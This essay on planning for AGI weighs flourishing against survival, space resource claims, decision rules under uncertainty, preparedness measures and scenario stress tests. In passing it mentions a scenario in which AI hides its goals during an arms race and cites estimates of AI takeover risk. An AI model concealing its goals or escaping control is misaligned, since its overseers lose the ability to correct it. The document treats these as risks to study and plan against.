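The hardest part of shaping a future society is making the changes last. Most attempts in the distant past to shape the future have left few traces, because later generations made their own decisions. Superintelligence could change that by making unbreakable contracts or enforcing a constitution indefinitely. This would give the people who set the terms much more lasting influence, but it would lock in their mistakes as firmly as their good work.

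It is also difficult to know whether a policy will raise or lower *F*. Suppose a policy has a 55 percent chance of raising *F* by one point and a 45 percent chance of lowering it by one. Its expected gain is only a tenth of a point, which reduces the advantage of 36 in the first example to 3.6.

MacAskill and Trammell's rough guess is that falling short of flourishing is about 100 times as big a problem as not surviving. They also think it is 10 to 100 times as neglected and 10 to 100 times as hard to make progress on, and that these two factors roughly cancel out. Taken literally, this makes work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival, but MacAskill and Trammell claim only that it is at least in "the same ballpark". That caution seems right, since every factor is a guess.

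Steering society toward a good future after AGI may be difficult for several reasons. Most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but very few care whether distant galaxies are used well, and some would oppose giving rights to AI systems. A single company can do useful alignment research, whereas rules for space or digital minds usually need governments to agree. Early work may also turn out to be irrelevant, because capable AI will give questions that come up late in an intelligence explosion far more attention than people can give them now.

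However, AI safety also looked hopeless not long ago. MacAskill himself was sceptical, but years of early research and new organisations made it a field where people could make progress. He and Trammell suggest working on "baby" versions of the later problems, such as choosing the values of current AI systems. That work could help with both losses, because an AI with decent values might produce a better future even if people lost control of it.

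Time may be the bigger obstacle. The two authors think this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away, but the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is that AGI will arrive sooner. If that forecast is right, a planner should put most new effort into survival and into the few decisions about the future that someone is about to make anyway.

### If reflection doesn't lead to agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would come to agree if they had enough time and good enough advice, as supporters of a long reflection often hope. People have done little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement may be misleading. Two people who walk in different directions from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Almost everyone values health and wealth because these are useful for many different purposes, but once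 everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for.

Moral philosophy gives only limited reason to expect that people will agree on what to aim for. If there are objective moral truths, superintelligent advisers might discover them, but people could find them too strange or demanding to follow. If there aren't, people who start with different values have no particular reason to end up with the same ones. Many people also wouldn't want to obey a version of themselves that had thought for a million years, just as politicians don't hire advisers to tell them their values are wrong.

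People who disagree about what to aim for could still reach a good result by trading. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar society, while a minority wants to create as many happy beings as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the minority could have every other galaxy that people can reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. Forethought considers this kind of compromise the most likely route to a nearly ideal future.

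Trade works less well between groups that want the same resources for incompatible purposes, such as worshipping two different gods. Threats are a bigger problem, because someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If suffering is worse than happiness is good, even a few such threats, if carried out, could cancel out much of the value of everything else.

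Compromise also requires that people with unusual views have something to bargain with. If one person in a hundred holds the best moral view, and rulers resemble the public, a sole ruler has a 1 percent chance of holding it, a group of ten rulers has a 10 percent chance of including someone who does, and a parliament of 500 has a 99 percent chance. This is another reason to spread power widely.

### Who would keep the options open

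A long reflection fails if even one actor makes an irreversible choice for everyone, so somebody has to be able to prevent that. Bostrom and colleagues accept that preventing a catastrophe might take intensive global surveillance or a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. But an authority with that much power could also make an irreversible choice for everyone itself.

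Suppose, with invented numbers, that without such an authority there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone makes a disastrous irreversible choice. The authority prevents all of these, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that it seizes power permanently. Over five years, the risk is 10 percent without the authority and 5 percent with it. Over 50 years, it is 64 percent without and 40 percent with, so a reflection that needs an authority for that long is very risky with or without it. It would be safer to forbid only a few specific acts and keep the period short.

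"Keep options open" also gives no answer when both choices permanently rule something out. Launching superintelligence soon could end humanity, while waiting means accepting the deaths that Bostrom counts in his work on timing. Counting the remaining options doesn't settle this, because the planner has to decide how much each one matters. The principle is much more helpful when only one choice is irreversible. For example, *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with people who hope for a "worthy successor" to humanity. A temporary limit on handing control to AI leaves both futures possible, while a permanent ban or an immediate handover doesn't.

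Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn want progress to come soon enough for existing people to enjoy some of the benefits. But the harm from waiting depends on what is delayed. A society could use AGI to develop medicines and postpone any decision about other galaxies without making any patient worse off.

MacAskill favours a slower transition. He told 80,000 Hours that economic growth of about 10 percent a year, roughly China's peak rate, seems good, which is far below the average of 70 percent in *AI 2040*. He favours this because institutions don't speed up along with technology. If the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years, the United States would have dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day.

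### Who may claim resources in space

Claims in space are a hard case because they matter little today but could eventually matter more than almost anything else. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates that spacecraft from Earth could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. Even the lower figure means more than 100 million stars for each person alive. Asteroid mining is a much nearer prospect, and MacAskill and Trammell think the rules for it could set precedents for other claims in space.

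The authors of these aims don't set out full rules for space, but each aim points towards a fairly clear policy.

| Aim | Policy a planner would probably choose |
|---|---|
| A specified ideal society | Divide everything now to fit the ideal, whether that means equal shares or untouched wilderness |
| One problem at a time | Settle disputes about asteroids as they arise, and leave the stars for later |
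| A long reflection | Let nobody settle other star systems until people have worked out what to do with them |
| Viatopia | Grant short leases nearby, leave the rest unclaimed and agree on a fair way to decide later |
| Drexler's proposal | Promise every major party a large share before anyone can take one by force |
| Bostrom and colleagues' criteria | Give everyone a share, reserve some for inexpensive good causes and stop settlers from gaining votes by copying themselves |

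The piecemeal policy is sensible for asteroids, but applying it to stars is dangerous. If mining companies may keep whatever they reach first, their lawyers will argue for the same rule later, when it could let whoever has the fastest spacecraft claim a galaxy. By the time this became urgent, the winner might be too powerful for anyone to stop.

Dividing everything now would avoid that race, and it might be easier now than later because nobody knows who would win. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather have a secure share than a small chance of everything. But permanent private shares could waste most of the potential value of space. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with copies of herself or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations, and she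 values the copies a thousand times as much. Acting separately, they would all make copies. If they all agreed to create the shared good instead, each would get a million galaxies' worth of it, which she would value a thousand times as much as one galaxy of copies. But each owner would do slightly better by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, so they would need to set up a way to enforce it before they scattered across the universe.

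Renewable leases within the solar system, combined with a ban on launching self-replicating spacecraft beyond it, would leave most of these possibilities open. A planner could adopt both policies without knowing how the galaxies should be used, and the ban wouldn't delay new medicines. But enforcing it would require someone to inspect launches throughout the solar system, and that much power carries risks. The ban would also have to be in place before anyone could build such a spacecraft, because one that left at a large fraction of the speed of light would be almost impossible to catch.

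## Choosing a plan when speed and governance are uncertain

A planner has to act before anyone knows how fast takeoff will be or whether governments will agree to slow it down. Decision theory has several rules for choosing under such uncertainty, and people who agree on every estimate can still arrive at different plans if they use different rules.

### Three plans in three worlds

Suppose a planner has three options. The first is to go fast and try to lead. The second is to press for a slowdown but keep a fallback, such as safety research and security measures that would still help if the slowdown never came. The third is to press for a slowdown with no fallback.

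The table gives each plan's chance of a good outcome in three possible worlds. All the numbers are invented. "Coordination is achievable" means the leading developers and governments would accept and keep to a common rule if someone pressed them hard enough.

| Plan | Coordination is achievable | It isn't, and takeoff is slow | It isn't, and takeoff is fast | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
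| Go fast and lead | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Press for a slowdown, with a fallback | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Stake everything on a slowdown | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, divide such choices into two steps. The planner first discards any plan that is never better than some other plan and is sometimes worse. All three plans pass this step, because each does better than either of the others in at least one world. The planner then chooses among the remaining plans, and no rule for choosing is best in every case.

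**Expected value.** This rule weights each outcome by the probability of the world it belongs to. Let *p* be the probability that coordination is achievable, and suppose the other two worlds are equally likely. The three plans then have these chances of a good outcome:

- go fast: 0.45
- slowdown with a fallback: 0.425 + 0.375*p*
- everything on a slowdown: 0.275 + 0.575*p*

The second plan is the best of the three when *p* is between about 7 and 75 percent. *AI 2040* gives something like its plan a 5 to 20 percent chance, which overlaps the bottom of this range. At 5 percent, going fast is ahead by less than one percentage point, while at 20 percent the second plan is ahead by five. The chance that coordination is achievable should be somewhat higher than the chance that it happens, since people may fail to try.

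Changing the odds of a fast takeoff has a limited effect on which plan is best. Even if takeoff is certain to be fast whenever coordination fails, the second plan beats going fast once *p* is above 12.5 percent. The upper limit on *p* stays at 75 percent because the fallback adds 0.15 in both worlds without coordination.

This rule's weakness is that it needs probabilities. Dominitz and Manski warn against "incredible certitude", which includes choosing precise probabilities with little credible basis. There is no long record of AI treaties from which to estimate *p*.

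**Maximin** picks the plan with the best worst case, regardless of probabilities. Here it favours going fast, although people often think of it as the cautious rule. The worst result of going fast is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the second plan. Maximin would favour going fast even if the fast world had a one in a thousand chance, and it gives no weight to the 0.35 that the second plan would gain if coordination were achievable. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes maximin's choices as often too conservative.

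**Minimax regret** picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best plan for the world that turns out to be real. Going fast has a regret of 0.40 when coordination is achievable, because it gives 0.45 and the best plan gives 0.85. The rule picks the second plan, whose regret is never more than 0.05.

Climate economists use this rule when they can't agree on how likely their models are to be right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) calculates the best policy under each of 100 model structures, then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. It averages over the uncertainties that it can put probabilities on and uses regret for the rest. A planner who trusted the even odds on takeoff speed but couldn't put a probability on coordination could do the same with the table. The plans'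 largest regrets would then be 0.40, 0.05 and 0.175, so the second plan would still be the best choice.

With minimax regret, however, adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose someone adds an emergency programme that scores 0.70 in the fast world but only 0.10 in the other two. Its largest regret is 0.75, which is too high for it to be chosen. But the second plan is now 0.45 behind the best option in the fast world, while going fast is never more than 0.40 behind in any world. The choice therefore switches to going fast, although neither plan's scores have changed. A planner who uses regret should check that the list of options is reasonably complete.

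### What the answer depends on

The second plan looks good mainly because its fallback works almost as well as racing when takeoff is fast. Changing only that entry gives these results:

| Second plan's chance in the fast world | Range of *p* in which it has the highest expected value | Its largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | above 0 and up to 78% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 7% to 75% | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 18% to 67% | 0.15 |
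| 0.10 | 22% to 60% | 0.20 |

If the entry is 0.30, the second plan is at least as good as going fast in every world, so the planner can rule out going fast without using any of the three rules. If the entry is 0.10, the fallback adds nothing in the fast world, and the second plan ties with the third on regret. The entry might be that low if pressing for a slowdown held back only the careful developers.

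It might also be low if the fallback needed too many things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* makes this criticism of Google's April 2025 safety plan, listing eight conditions and arguing that the plan fails if any one is false. If each condition had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, all eight would be true only 43 percent of the time. If each had a backup that worked half the time when the condition was false, the figure would rise to 66 percent. Real conditions are seldom independent, but the example shows why a plan should have more than one way to succeed.

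Other people would instead say the table overstates the first two plans' chances in worlds where coordination fails. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, compares several paths and finds an acceptable level of risk only in one, where countries build an "off switch" for dangerous AI development and then halt it. If the fallback added only 0.02 in each world where coordination fails, relying entirely on a slowdown would beat the second plan whenever *p* was above 29 percent. So the two camps may disagree more about whether anything besides a treaty could work than about the odds of getting one.

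### Preparing the option to slow down

The second plan is to prepare the means to slow AI research before deciding whether to use them. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States should do this in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress (IFP). They start from the uncertainty about how much automated research would speed up AI. If the acceleration is sudden, governments won't have time to build those means from scratch.

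IFP treats pacing as an "if-then" policy. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and at what level they become so. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research, defences or products for customers. Progress could still be much faster than it is today.

The report recommends 23 preparatory measures and sets five conditions for choosing them:

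- they target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- they slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- they cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger never appears;
- they don't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- they don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

One measure would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Others would create a consortium to develop ways of checking how a rival uses its chips. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on such methods. Without better verification technology, an agreement might need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, so a government that wanted a narrow limit might have to accept a complete halt instead.

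A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that preparing the tools for coordination is worth paying for. Suppose coordination has a 20 percent chance of being politically achievable, and preparation raises the chance that the tools are ready in time from 30 to 60 percent. If coordination raises the chance of a good outcome by 35 percentage points, preparation adds about two points overall. Even if the chance that coordination is politically achievable is only 5 percent, preparation adds about half a point, which is a lot for a few hundred million dollars a year.

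*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a similar case for any transformative AI. Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise, protect whistleblowers and write rules that officials can update quickly, but to avoid heavy regulation for now. They think markets won't deal with dangers that fall mostly on third parties, but that strict early rules could push development abroad and might regulate the wrong things. Their policies would cost taxpayers money but place little burden on companies. In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) likewise values the IFP measures for the extra options they would give governments.

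I think the case for preparing is strong, but "low regret" means something narrower here than in the decision table. IFP's conditions limit the regret of having acted if the danger turns out to be small, but not the regret of having done too little if it turns out to be large. A country with excellent inspectors it never used could still do very badly in a fast takeoff. Winter and Bullock go too far when they suggest that virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing, since officials have limited attention and new powers can fall into the wrong hands.

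Preparation therefore needs a trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider assumptions of a distant AGI when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends agreeing in advance how to respond to such signs, because companies' current policies are good at controlling each company's own releases but poor at adapting when the wider situation changes. If takeoff lasts a year and a legislature needs nine months to pass a law after the trigger, only three months remain. A law that already authorised a limit would save most of those nine months.

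### Testing policies against scenarios

Planners can also test a policy without assigning probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that differ in AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. It gives no likelihoods and leaves out British government action so that officials can add their own policies and consider what would happen.

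The office suggests three exercises. In a stress test, officials try one policy in every scenario and see where it fails. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the third, they introduce a shock, such as safety tests that stop working, and check whether the plan still works.

As an example of a stress test, consider an international rule that halts frontier training once AI can do most AI research by itself.

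| Scenario | What the world looks like by 2030 | How the rule would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows and AI causes little disruption | It never takes effect and costs little |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but many countries and companies are near the front | It isn't needed yet, and would be hard to enforce later |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, and allies share safety standards | Allies might accept it, but would struggle to check compliance |
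| Transformation Economy | Two American companies dominate and many people lose their jobs | Washington could enforce it, but London couldn't |
| Take-Off | AI surpasses experts and hides its goals during an arms race | It is needed most, but comes too late unless inspectors are already in place |

The test suggests setting up inspections early and leaving the halt conditional. It also shows that Britain's influence over the pace depends heavily on who leads the industry.

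In Take-Off, the only fast scenario, AI surpasses human experts from 2029 onwards, but the AI Futures Project now thinks this could well happen before 2028, so a policy that works in all five scenarios could still be too slow. Take-Off also combines speed with poor security and almost no cooperation. If a policy fails there, officials can't tell which of these caused the failure. For the original 2023 set, the office cut 32 combinations of extremes to 13, and experts chose five. Someone could go back and write the missing scenario, a fast takeoff with good cooperation.

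*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids this problem by giving its scenarios more than one ending. In one scenario, a plateau in AI progress can lead to a calm period in which people adapt, or to a late breakthrough and a wave of hacking after someone removes the safeguards from an open model. A planner who prepared only for the plateau would not be ready for the second ending.

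The Department of Health and Social Care tested its strategy against only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. This fits Sarma and colleagues' advice that planning for hard cases often produces tools that also help in easier ones. But the department can't learn from those three scenarios which investments it would regret if progress stalled.

### Which measures survive a wrong forecast

If a measure turns out to be unnecessary, it may have wasted some money or made the world more dangerous. The table separates these cases.

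| Measure | When it is useful | If the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Protect models from theft | At any speed | It still stops spies and criminals |
| Repair software and screen orders for DNA | At any speed | It still prevents ordinary hacking and some pandemics |
| Report AI incidents and protect whistleblowers | At any speed | Companies do some extra paperwork |
| Build devices that verify how rivals use chips | Mostly if coordination succeeds | Much of the money is wasted |
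| Agree on US–Chinese safety guidelines | Only if coordination succeeds | Diplomats lose time |
| Skip safety tests to stay ahead | Perhaps if a worse rival is about to win | Everyone bears extra risk for nothing |
| Pause alone for several years | If rivals follow | A less careful developer takes the lead |
| Ban new data centres permanently | If more computing power would mostly do harm | Patients wait longer for cures, and other countries keep building |
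| Stockpile chips under a treaty | If the treaty lasts | A collapse leads to a much faster race |

The first three are the easiest to recommend because they are worth doing at any takeoff speed, although their deadlines depend on it. In August, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model that can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026, so repairs that take three years would come too late to prevent the first attacks. Early alignment research also belongs in this group, and the advice to aim it at fast takeoffs is useful for choosing which projects to do first.

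Verification is a fairly safe bet, although its value depends partly on coordination. If talks between governments fail, American companies could still use the same devices to assure one another that, for example, they are keeping dangerous biological data out of training. A permanent ban is a much worse bet because it is hard to reverse, and the IFP report warns that frightened politicians may choose one if nobody has prepared something better.

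It is harder to say whether extending the American lead is a robust choice. IFP thinks tighter chip controls, protection against distillation and better security could, at best, increase the lead from about eight months to more than two years. That would be very valuable if the US government used the time for safety. But the lead could also tempt the government to seek dominance, and Chinese leaders might respond with sabotage or refuse to negotiate. I would consider extending the lead robust only if the government committed in advance to how it would use the time.

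Some rules become more restrictive as takeoff speeds up. The AI Futures Project suggests barring companies from using a model to help with AI research until nine months after it finishes training. Like Amodei's shorter waiting period, this would slow research most when new models are far better than old ones. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research should expect the rule to have little effect, so they have less reason to oppose it.

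To enforce the rule, auditors would have to recognise when a model was helping with AI research, which companies might disguise as safety work. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on each company's total risk would be better in theory, because it would reward a company for making its systems safer as well as for slowing down. But assessing risk is subjective, and officials could use their judgements to punish a company they disliked. A rule that set a fixed share of computing power, such as 70 percent for outside customers, would give them less room to do this.

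### Who is planning

So far "the planner" could have been anyone, but few people can choose freely among the rows of the decision table. Sarma and colleagues point out that planners also differ in their goals and attitudes to risk.

A company controls its own training runs, its security and what its models do inside the laboratory. It can ask for a common rule but can't impose one, so it needs a fallback. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes one possibility, in which a company works out how fast it can advance safely and promises not to go faster unless it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Every company may think its rivals are less cautious, so an outside auditor should decide whether the exception applies.

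A government can bind every developer in its territory, pay for defences and negotiate with other governments. It can also raise the probability of coordination in the table by building a team of inspectors and making an offer. A government that waits to see whether coordination is achievable may be waiting for evidence that only its own offer could produce. This applies mainly to the United States and China. Britain can test models, strengthen its hospitals and try to influence Washington, but it can't set the pace for American laboratories.

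**A funder** can support several plans at once. It should ask what its next grant would add, since the most important work may already have plenty of money. Only about 50 people work on verification, so a philanthropist who could hire suitable researchers for $200,000 each could double the field for $10 million a year. The same sum would add little to a frontier company's budget.

Funders and researchers also have to decide how much political support to expect. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7 percent with the strongest political will to 75 percent when hardly anyone makes an effort. He argues that most work should focus on cases with fairly little political will, where the leaders and staff of AI companies matter most. In one of these cases, a small team inside a company tries to get as much safety research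 as possible from its AI systems with limited computing power. Such a team can prepare its experiments before the company reaches AGI.
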